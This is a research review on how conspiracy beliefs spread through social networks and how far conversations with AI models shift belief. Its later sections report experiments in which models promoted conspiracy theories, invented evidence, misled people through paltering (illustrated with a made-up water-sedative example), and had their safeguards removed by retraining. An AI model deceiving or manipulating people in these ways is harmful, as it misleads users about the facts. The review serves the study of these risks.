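*Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tracked 15 conspiracy theories in 7.6 million tweets by 7,416 users during the first wave of COVID-19. The theories included claims that 5G radio towers caused the illness, that hospitals were secretly empty, and that Bill Gates was plotting to depopulate the planet. The researchers used language models, tuned on hand-labelled tweets, to separate tweets that endorsed a theory from those that criticised or merely mentioned it. They counted a user as adopting a theory when the user first tweeted an endorsement of it, so the study measured public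 endorsement.

For each user, the researchers counted the contacts who had shared a given theory in the previous 14 days. Contacts were people linked to the user by a retweet or a reply. They then estimated the hazard of endorsement, which is the rate at which people who have not yet endorsed a theory begin to do so.

The rate at which users first endorsed any conspiracy theory rose with the first few endorsing contacts and soon levelled off. The rate of later endorsements kept rising with the number of endorsing contacts, and was almost twice as high with four or more as with one. Tschofenig and colleagues conclude that social reinforcement follows the pattern expected of complex contagion mainly after people have endorsed their first theory.

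The later curve is weaker evidence of reinforcement than it may seem, because the hazard also rises under simple contagion. If each contact has the same small, independent chance of persuading a user, four contacts will persuade people at four times the rate of one. The ratio will be lower if users also pick up theories elsewhere, such as from news sites. If these sources have as much influence as two contacts, going from one endorsing contact to four will exactly double the hazard, without any reinforcement. The curve shows that the number of endorsers matters more for later endorsements than for the first, but it does not show a threshold.

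### One theory leads to another

A user's own history made a much larger difference than the number of contacts who had endorsed a theory. Just after a first endorsement, a user's hazard of endorsing another theory was nearly 20 times that of users who had not endorsed any. The hazard took about 17 days to return to its starting level after a first endorsement and about 38 days after a seventh.

These figures do not compare the same people over time. Users who reach a seventh theory are those who endorse theories most readily, and Tschofenig and colleagues acknowledge that this selection could explain part of the pattern. Some of the jump may also come from bursts of activity, since a person who has just tweeted may tweet about something else within the hour. The language models also missed many endorsements. For two of the 15 theories, they found fewer than 40 per cent of the endorsements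 in the hand-labelled test data, so a user's first recorded endorsement may not have been their first.

Users moved more easily to some theories than to others, whereas a general burst of activity should make them more likely to endorse every theory. Tschofenig and colleagues sorted the theories into six groups by how similar the endorsing tweets were, with one group containing the theories about vaccines, Gates and a suppressed cure. Among users who endorsed two theories from one group and then two from a group new to them, the median gap was 21.9 hours between the first two endorsements, 75.8 hours before the move to the new group, and 23.4 hours between the last two. The researchers call this slow move into a new group, followed by faster adoption within it, the settler effect. The effect disappeared when they grouped the theories by the date they appeared or by the date they peaked.

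Users most often began by endorsing the claim that mainstream media deliberately mislead the public. Fewer began with the Gates theory, but those who did were more likely to go on to endorse another theory.

To explain these patterns, Tschofenig and colleagues give each person a position θ in a space of possible beliefs, and each theory a position σ. The closer the two are, the more readily the person adopts the theory:

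hazard = μ · exp(−‖σ − θ‖² / ρ)

Here μ is the basic rate of adoption and ρ determines how much distance matters. A person who adopts a theory moves a fraction α of the way towards it, to (1 − α)θ + ασ. This brings them closer to other theories in the same area, which makes those theories easier to adopt. The person then drifts slowly back.

The researchers compared this model with two others. In one, adopting a theory changed nothing, and in the other it made people more open to every theory for a while. Only the model in which people move reproduced the whole pattern, including the settler effect. However, all 500 simulated people started from the same position, so the comparison could not test the simpler explanation that some people were closer to certain conspiracy theories from the start.

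### Stopping the first endorsement

Tschofenig and colleagues also simulated three ways of slowing the spread, using their estimated hazards and a network of 4,516 of the users. They scored each by how much it reduced the area under the adoption curve, which shrinks when endorsements are delayed as well as when they are prevented.

| Simulated intervention | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|
| Users cannot post for 4 hours after endorsing a theory | about 8% |
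| Users cannot post for a week after endorsing a theory | about 69% |
| The platform hides 95% of conspiracy posts from contacts | about 82% |
| A warning stops 50% of new endorsements | about 73% |

The warning does well because it stops a post that might have influenced other people and also keeps the user from becoming more open to further theories, whereas hiding a post only stops it from influencing others.

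This advantage depends on the assumption that endorsing one theory makes a person more open to the next. If some people were instead keen on conspiracy theories all along, preventing one endorsement would not make another less likely. The simulation's design also favored warnings, because anyone who heeded one became permanently immune to that theory. It favored hiding posts too, because users could pick up a new theory only if a contact had visibly shared it. An AI that talked people out of a claim before they posted it would act at the same point as the warning, but the simulation cannot be used to estimate how often it would succeed.

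### Why exposure-response curves can mislead

An exposure-response curve plots the chance that a person adopts a belief against the number of exposures or sources. Outside experiments, researchers have to draw it by comparing different people, and people with many friends who hold the belief also differ in other ways from people with few.

Friends tend to be alike, so a resident who distrusts the water company probably has distrustful friends. If they all read the same leaflet about the sedative and believe it, the curve will show belief rising with the number of believing friends, even though none of them influenced the others. Mønsted and colleagues used bots partly to reduce this problem.

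Pooling different groups can also make simple contagion look as if it has a threshold. Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent contagion complexity*, simulated 256 people in two communities with few links between them. Each exposure had a 1 per cent chance of causing adoption in one community and a 4 per cent chance in the other. Both communities followed simple contagion, but the single curve the researchers fitted to everybody was S-shaped.

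This happens because the number of exposures indicates which community a person belongs to. Someone with two adopting contacts probably lives in the less receptive community, where two exposures lead to adoption about 2 per cent of the time. Someone with eight probably lives in the more receptive one, where eight exposures lead to adoption 28 per cent of the time. Four times as many exposures therefore seem to make adoption 14 times as likely, although within either community they make it less than four times as likely.

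*Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same illusion in a model with many groups whose members differed widely in how easily they passed something on. The pooled data showed hardly any spread when there were few adopters, then a sudden jump as their number grew. Simpson's paradox is a trend that appears in pooled data but disappears or reverses within each group.

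The illusion did not always appear in the simulations by Tang and colleagues. The curve stayed close to simple contagion when the receptive people were scattered across both communities or when the communities mixed freely. They also developed a test that compares how well one shared curve and several separate curves predict the behaviour of people left out of the analysis. The test worked on simulated data, but nobody has yet used it to show that observers had mistaken a real contagion in this way. Conspiracy theories are an obvious candidate, because receptive people often follow each other and so see more endorsements.

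### When two beliefs help each other

Researchers can also misread how a rumour spreads when people believe more than one. Suppose a second rumour in the town holds that the mayor secretly owns the water company. Residents who believe only the sedative rumour persuade 2 per cent of the people they talk to, while those who believe both persuade 6 per cent because they can offer a motive. If the share of believers who accept both rumours rises from a tenth to half, the average rate of persuasion rises from 2.4 to 4 per cent. A researcher who knew only about the sedative rumour would see it becoming more persuasive as it spread and might conclude that people were responding to the number of believers.

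Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, proved that two simple contagions that help each other spread can produce exactly the same rise in cases as one complex contagion in a population where everyone mixes with everyone else. Even perfect records of the first contagion would not be enough to tell which process was at work. In their simulations on networks of 10,000 people, the number of infected neighbours people had when they caught something distinguished both processes from an ordinary simple contagion, but not from each other.

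Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues conclude that measuring social reinforcement by observation alone is practically impossible, because countless ideas interact in any real society. Tschofenig and colleagues reduce the problem by following 15 theories together, but they could not follow everything else that might make a user more receptive, such as a growing distrust of the government. An experiment can randomly assign how many endorsers each person sees, so that the number doesn't depend on what else the person believes.

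### What people see in their feeds

A post in someone's feed can influence them only if they notice it. Hodas and Lerman (2013), in *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, argued that contagion on social media looks complex mainly because researchers overlook this. They studied links shared on Twitter in 2010 and votes cast in 2009 on Digg, a site where users recommended news stories to their followers. Averaged over all users, the chance of sharing a link on Twitter rose with the first few exposures and then levelled off, while the chance of voting for a story on Digg rose and then fell. Other researchers had taken such curves as signs of complex contagion.

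Hodas and Lerman found a different explanation in how people read. Most users start at the top of the feed and stop before the end. Those who follow many accounts receive so many posts that newer ones soon push any given post below the point where they stop reading. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (Lerman, 2016) describes experiments in which people recommended items from a list of 100. Items near the top received three to five times as much attention as those lower down, only because of their position.

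The averages are misleading because only people who follow many accounts can receive many exposures. For example, half of all users might follow few accounts and respond to 5 per cent of exposures, while the other half follow many and respond to 1 per cent. After two exposures, the average chance of sharing would be 5.9 per cent. Only those who follow many accounts would receive five exposures, and their chance of sharing would then be 4.9 per cent. The average curve would fall even though every user becomes more likely to share with each exposure. Lerman reports that when researchers separated Twitter users who followed many accounts from those who followed few, both curves rose steadily.

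For Twitter, Hodas and Lerman's model is roughly

P(share) = P₀ · F(n) · [1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)]

Here vᵢ is the chance that the user notices the i-th exposure, which depends on the post's age and how many accounts the user follows, and P₀ is a constant for the site. The part in square brackets is the chance of noticing at least one exposure, as in simple contagion. F(n) is the extra effect of knowing that n friends have shared the link. The model predicted what users would do in the next 30 seconds with an average error of 0.5 per cent on Twitter, and a version for Digg had an average error of 1.5 per cent.

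Hodas and Lerman call the result simple contagion because the chance of sharing rises with every exposure, but they don't mean that the exposures are independent. F(n) is a form of social reinforcement, and their predictions were consistently biased when they left it out. F(n) was small on Twitter, which did not show users how many of their friends had shared a link, and large on Digg, where a badge beside each story showed how many friends had voted for it. The badge might have worked as an endorsement, but popular stories on Digg were also easier to find in other ways.

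Reinforcement can still play a role, depending on what a site displays. People may respond to the size of a crowd when they can see it, and otherwise to whichever posts they happen to notice. As with Mønsted's hashtags, these data measure sharing rather than belief, and most of the links were probably not about fringe beliefs.

### Fit with existing beliefs

The same claim might spread as a simple contagion among some people and a complex one among others. *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn, 2024) showed how this could happen if people prefer beliefs that fit together. In its model, a belief is a link between two ideas, with a strength from −1 to +1. Three beliefs that link three ideas in a triangle are coherent if the product of their strengths is positive.

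Three beliefs link the ideas of the water company, goodness and drugging people. A trusting resident thinks that the company is good (+1), that drugging people is not good (−1) and that the company does not drug people (−1). The product is +1, so these beliefs are coherent. Accepting the rumour would change the last belief to +1 and the product to −1, making the beliefs incoherent. A distrustful resident differs only in thinking that the company is not good (−1). Their product is already −1, and accepting the rumour would raise it to +1 and make their beliefs coherent.

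When somebody mentions the rumour, the listener's belief in it changes as follows, using the settings from the main simulations:

new belief = old belief + 1.5 × (speaker's belief) + (product of the listener's other two beliefs)

Results above 1 or below −1 are cut back to those limits. The distrustful resident starts at −1 and hears the rumour from a believer. The result is −1 + 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is cut back to 1, so one conversation produces complete belief. The trusting resident moves to −1 + 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 after the first conversation, 0 after the second and 0.5 after the third. Three believers in a row are enough to persuade this resident, but a sceptic who speaks after the first believer will return the belief to −1.

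Aiyappa and colleagues simulated a person with 39 contacts and varied the share of contacts who held a new set of beliefs. When the person's own beliefs were incoherent, the chance of switching rose quickly and then levelled off, as in simple contagion. When they were coherent, the chance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off. The new beliefs spread better on random networks when existing beliefs were incoherent, and on clustered networks when they were coherent.

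This theory has no data on real beliefs behind it, but it matters for persuasion by AI because its rule counts conversations and ignores who the speaker is. One patient speaker could therefore convince the trusting resident by raising the rumour three times, provided that no sceptic interrupted. Once the distrustful resident believes the rumour, one conversation with a sceptic only lowers the belief to 0.5, and it takes three in a row to turn it into disbelief. Someone who wanted to debunk the rumour might do better to restore the resident's trust in the company first.

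### Entering a fringe belief and going deeper

Aiyappa's model seems to contradict what Tschofenig and colleagues found on Twitter. If a first conspiracy theory has to displace a coherent set of beliefs, people should need several endorsers to adopt it and fewer to adopt more theories. But on Twitter, the number of endorsers mattered less for a person's first endorsement than for later ones.

This may be because the researchers collected accounts through two hashtags, #coronahoax and #virushoax, so the sample probably contains many people who already distrusted the official account of the pandemic. For them, a first conspiracy theory may have settled doubts they already had. The study offers little evidence about how someone who trusts doctors and newspapers comes to endorse such a theory, though a threshold is most plausible in that case. The settler effect fits the model better, since users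 were slow to endorse an unfamiliar kind of theory and quick to endorse others like it.

The quick levelling-off still fits poorly with a strict threshold. If public endorsement depends little on a third or fourth contact despite the risk of ridicule, private belief may depend on those contacts even less, at least among people who are already suspicious.

The case for reinforcement is a little stronger when people go deeper into fringe beliefs, but a doubling of the hazard is small compared with the twentyfold increase after a first endorsement. Even if much of that twentyfold increase reflects who these users already were, a person's existing beliefs seem to matter more than how many contacts agree.

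The effect of an AI would then depend on how trusting a person is. A distrustful person may need only one plausible source to adopt a fringe belief, and an AI could be that source. A trusting person is more likely to need several, so an experiment on whether AI can stand in for human endorsers should include people who start out trusting the accepted account.

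## How far can one conversation with an AI move belief in a fringe claim?

In experiments, a conversation of five to ten minutes with an AI typically raises or lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 to 25 points on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The people who moved this far already believed the theory or were unsure about it. Nobody has measured how many fewer endorsers they needed to convince them after the conversation.

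### Arguing believers out of a conspiracy theory

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, such as a desire for certainty or control. If that were the whole explanation, evidence should hardly change believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that believers had not seen good enough evidence against their theories. Believers often know more about their theory than the people arguing with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can fail to address the evidence that convinced either of them.

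The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded people who rated their theory below 50. They randomly assigned the rest to a conversation in which the AI either tried to refute their particular reasons over three rounds or discussed a neutral subject. All of them knew they were talking to an AI.

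In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. After the conversation in the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of the debunking group rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. Most people in the debunking group still leaned towards their theory, but with less confidence. The effect was only about 6 points among those who considered the theory most important to their worldview.

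In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued a warning to readers about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset that September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 originally reported. The average reduction is still about 20 per cent of a person's initial belief. The figures in points given above come from the original analysis.

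Later experiments found similar effects. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced confidence in claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election among Republicans who endorsed them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that debunking also works when people believe the AI is human. Costello, Pennycook and Rand helped to write both papers, so replications by other groups are especially valuable. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* (2026) mentions two such replications, by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students.

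### Arguing undecided people either way

The same method can promote a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and took part only if they rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they also allowed the AI to invent evidence. Participants could send up to ten messages, and the researchers again measured private belief.

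The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. Average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Its safeguards made little difference, because it tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence.

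An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the participants' theories false, so on average people were about as easy to mislead as to correct.

None of the four experiments included a neutral conversation for comparison. The researchers chose the AI's side at random, so the gap of nearly 26 points that opened between the two groups in the first experiment is well supported. Dividing that gap into a rise and a fall assumes that belief would not have changed without persuasion. That seems reasonable, since ratings hardly changed in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's control groups.

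Although the average changes in the first experiment were similar, 16 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. However, part of the difference could come from the scale, because participants who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points and those who start below 40 can't fall by 40. The average starting belief was 55, so more participants probably lacked room to rise that far than to fall that far.

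### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief still fell by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but rose by only 4.6 points when it argued for one, well under half the rise in the second experiment. The fact-check rated 5.9 per cent of its supporting claims false, down from 22.8 per cent.

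The instruction reduced the average rise in belief in two ways. In 14.8 per cent of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as told. Often it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o did promote the theory, but raised belief only 64 per cent as much as before. If it had stayed as persuasive as before when it promoted the theory, the failures to comply alone would have cut the average rise from 11.9 points to about 8. They therefore explain roughly half of the drop, and weaker arguments explain the other half.

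Costello and colleagues recruited separate samples for these experiments, and participants in the third were about ten years younger on average, so comparing 11.9 with 4.6 is less reliable than a comparison within a single experiment. But the third experiment randomly assigned people to an AI that debunked or one that promoted, and with the accuracy instruction, the AI was clearly better at debunking.

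### Misleading with true statements

An AI can mislead people without saying anything false. Most of the claims GPT-4o used to promote conspiracy theories were accurate, even when it had permission to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. With the accuracy instruction, belief rose by 5.1 points.

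Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. To support the invented rumour about a sedative in the water, an AI might say that the water company changed its treatment process last spring and has refused to publish the minutes of the meeting where it made the decision. Both statements could be true, but the AI would leave out that the change was a routine response to a new regulation and that the company never publishes its minutes.

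A fact-checker who looked at each sentence separately would find no errors. To catch paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, a safeguard has to judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion. GPT-4o sometimes seems to have done this when it abandoned a theory partway through arguing for it, but in most conversations it kept arguing for the theory.

### Differences between models

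In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 participants to one of four models, all among the most advanced at the time. Each model had its usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory, with the three versions of GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried | Supporting claims rated false |
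|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. This is why belief fell instead of staying the same. Claude, Grok and Gemini also lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when told to argue against the theory.

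Inventing more evidence did not make a model more persuasive. Of the three models that complied, Claude had the largest effect, though its proportion of false claims was about half that of either of the others. The newer models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation.

GPT-5.2 shows that a company can build a capable model that mostly will not promote conspiracy theories, but this protects only the people who talk to it. Someone who wants to spread a theory can choose another model or retrain one to remove its safeguards, as the researchers did for the first experiment.

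### Who moved most

Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments to find out which participants were easiest to persuade. For different kinds of participant, they estimated the "swing", which is how much higher belief would end up if the AI argued for the theory than if it argued against it. The average swing was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter.

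People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, but frequent AI users moved less. More educated participants moved slightly less. Political views, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference. The swing also varied by subject. It was 38.7 points for the theory that the 11 September 2001 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 points for theories about a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

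As in the invented town of Easton, this variation could matter more than the average.

### People who were never undecided

Choosing undecided participants makes it fairer to compare how well the AI raises and lowers belief, because their belief has room to move both ways. But most people reject a fringe belief, so the experiments leave out the typical person an AI would have to persuade. An AI that moves someone from 55 to 69 may have no effect on someone who starts at 5. Even with the same 14-point rise, that person would end up at 19 and still think the claim was probably false. The participants had also picked their own theories, so each of them already found some merit in the one they discussed.

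This gap is serious because people who trust the accepted account are the most likely to need several endorsers. Costello and colleagues call sowing doubt among sceptics an important next step for research.

Firm believers have received more attention, with mixed results. In the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, belief in election fraud fell most among the strongest deniers of the official result. But their belief had more room to fall, and people can hold a belief strongly without it being important to them. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on an analysis of the conversations from the 2024 study, in which the people most invested in a theory resisted the most. Some dismissed the AI as gullible, and one told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues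 argue that ratings taken before and after a conversation miss these reactions, and that whether an AI persuades people depends partly on what they think it is and whose side they think it is on.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human persuaders using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most conversations were about ten ordinary British policy questions, so the experiments measured political attitudes rather than fringe beliefs. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the position again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a neutral conversation.

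Ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved them by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants moved them by 7.2. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did.

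Among people who had opposed their assigned position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

Another experiment tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence. This is weak evidence about whether people would publicly endorse fringe claims, because giving a few pence to a respected charity is much easier than defending a ridiculed belief.

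All these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. Endorsements from such persuaders probably matter most in a complex contagion.

### Why the AI persuades more

The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers tried to improve the humans and slow down the AI to find out whether these differences explained the AI's lead.

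Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by a point, too little to rule out chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

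When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference in persuasion was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The most likely explanation is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate, since their sense that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

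The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the AI's lead depends on length and speed, because the researchers assigned the restrictions at random but not the number of claims. The restrictions also gave people more time to think of objections between messages, which may have made the AI less persuasive regardless of how many facts it used.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims would persuade more. Each one might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, one AI could give a claim some of the credibility it usually gains from having several supporters.

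Facts also seem to matter in debunking. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) compared eight versions of the debunking conversation among 1,297 participants and found that the effect held in most of them. Costello and colleagues cite it to argue that AI persuades mainly by presenting a lot of relevant evidence.

However, the number of claims an AI makes cannot fully explain how well it promotes fringe beliefs. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, the number of checkable claims per conversation, averaged over both sides, only fell from 12.6 to 12.0. Yet GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, even when it tried. Both sides of an ordinary policy question have plenty of true facts to use, but a false theory has fewer good ones, and an AI that is allowed to invent evidence can fill the gaps.

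### From a shift in belief to a shift in threshold

We need extra assumptions to work out how many fewer endorsers a person requires after a 12-point rise in belief. A small example can make those assumptions explicit.

Suppose a resident rates the sedative rumour at 40 out of 100 and will adopt it once the rating reaches 70. Each neighbour who endorses it adds 10 points. The resident needs three neighbours to cover the gap of 30 points. If a conversation with an AI first raises the rating to 52, the gap is 18 points and two neighbours are enough. In general,

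threshold = (c − b) / g

rounded up to a whole number. Here b is the person's belief before anyone endorses the claim, c is the level at which they adopt it, and g is the number of points that each endorser adds. A conversation that adds s points lowers the threshold by s/g before rounding. An AI that argued against the rumour and lowered the rating by 12 points would raise the resident's threshold from three neighbours to five.

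The answer depends heavily on g, which none of these experiments measured. If each neighbour added only 2 points, the resident would need 15 of them, and a conversation that added 12 points would replace six. A conversation can replace more endorsers when each one has less influence. Someone who started at 60 would pass 70 after the conversation alone and need no neighbours, like the converts in Easton.

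The formula assumes that neighbours add as much after the conversation as before it, which may not be true. If they mostly repeat evidence the AI has already given, each might now add only 6 points. The resident would still need three of them to cover the remaining 18, so the threshold would be unchanged even though belief had risen by 12 points. The conversation could also make the neighbours more persuasive, for instance by giving the resident a reason to take their complaints of drowsiness seriously. If each then added 18 points, one would be enough.

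It also assumes that adoption depends only on how strongly a person believes the claim, which may be roughly true of private belief but not of public endorsement. An AI could raise the confidence of the resident who keeps quiet at the parents' evening by another 5 points, but the other people there would be no friendlier to the claim.

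## Do personal tailoring, repetition and agreement add to the effect?

Personal information about the listener makes an AI only slightly more persuasive, and the gains from repeated conversations seem to level off. An AI that agrees with its users can make them more certain, but mainly of beliefs they already lean towards. A chatbot with a memory can combine all three, because it tailors its replies to the user, returns to earlier subjects and may agree more as it learns the user's views.

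### Tailoring to personal data

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. As in the comparison with elite debaters, which Hackenburg also led, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The conversations averaged nine minutes.

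Researchers tried three kinds of tailoring. The first and simplest added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the model's instructions. The second trained the model on conversations that came with these details and nine more facts, such as the participant's age and political party. The third used another model to choose which of several draft replies was most likely to persuade that person. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

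Other changes to the AI made a larger difference. In the table, post-training means any training after a model has learned from a large body of general text.

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to personal data | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
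| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, compared with older | 3.5 |

Picking the best draft helped the most advanced commercial models much less, by about 0.6 points on average.

The changes that persuaded people most also tended to make the AI use more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the effect of tailoring was roughly equal to that of one and a half extra claims. But more claims also meant more errors. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims rated accurate by a fact-check fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

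The errors seem to be more a side effect of persuasion than a cause of it. Telling one model to make up information increased its share of false claims without making it more persuasive.

The effect of tailoring looks even smaller as a change in threshold. In the earlier example, each neighbour's endorsement of the sedative rumour added 10 points, so the extra 0.43 points from tailoring would equal about 4% of one endorsement. If residents' starting beliefs were spread evenly, only about four in 100 would need one fewer neighbour to endorse the rumour.

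### Why personal data seemed to help GPT-4 more

A smaller experiment had suggested a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

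Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had personal data about them had 81.2 per cent higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a person. When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher than with a human opponent, a difference that could have been due to chance. The original paper concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive.

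That conclusion rested on a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues again compared GPT-4 with and without personal data. Personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent. That range is compatible with a large benefit, a very small one or none, so the two studies conflict much less than they first appeared to.

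If personal data did help more in the debates, the short format may explain why. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered more than in Hackenburg's experiments, where the models had room for many arguments.

AI agents could also learn about people from their replies. A resident who tells an AI that the water tastes strange has given it a specific concern to answer, even if it doesn't know the resident's age or politics. Hackenburg's result therefore shows only that extra personal data adds little once a conversation is under way. Answering a person's own doubts may still add to the effect.

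The debates were also unusual because participants had to defend a side chosen at random, which tended to make them favour that side. In an early version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people who debated another person moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position on a five-point scale. Those who debated a GPT-4 that had their personal data moved 0.14 points towards its position.

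### Talking to the same AI again

Researchers know less about repeated conversations. In the experiment on genetically modified crops, citing the same expert again soon stopped raising confidence. If people treat an AI as a single source, its later conversations should add less than its first.

A Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found that trust, at least, keeps growing for several days. In the study, 992 people talked to an AI about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The AI received summaries of the earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a questionnaire in another, and no personal information in the third.

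In all three groups, participants felt closer to the AI as the days passed, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Each of these ratings rose by less than 0.2 standard deviations per day. Giving the AI a memory did not speed up any of the increases. On the first day, participants were less willing to take advice from the AIs instructed to personalise.

Every group talked to an AI, so part of the rise could have come from growing used to the study. Relationship advice is also very different from a claim that most people reject. But after five days, people whose AI either had a memory or had no personal information about them felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. This could matter for thresholds, because a resident who takes the rumour to an AI instead of to friends may hear from fewer believers, but also from fewer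 sceptics.

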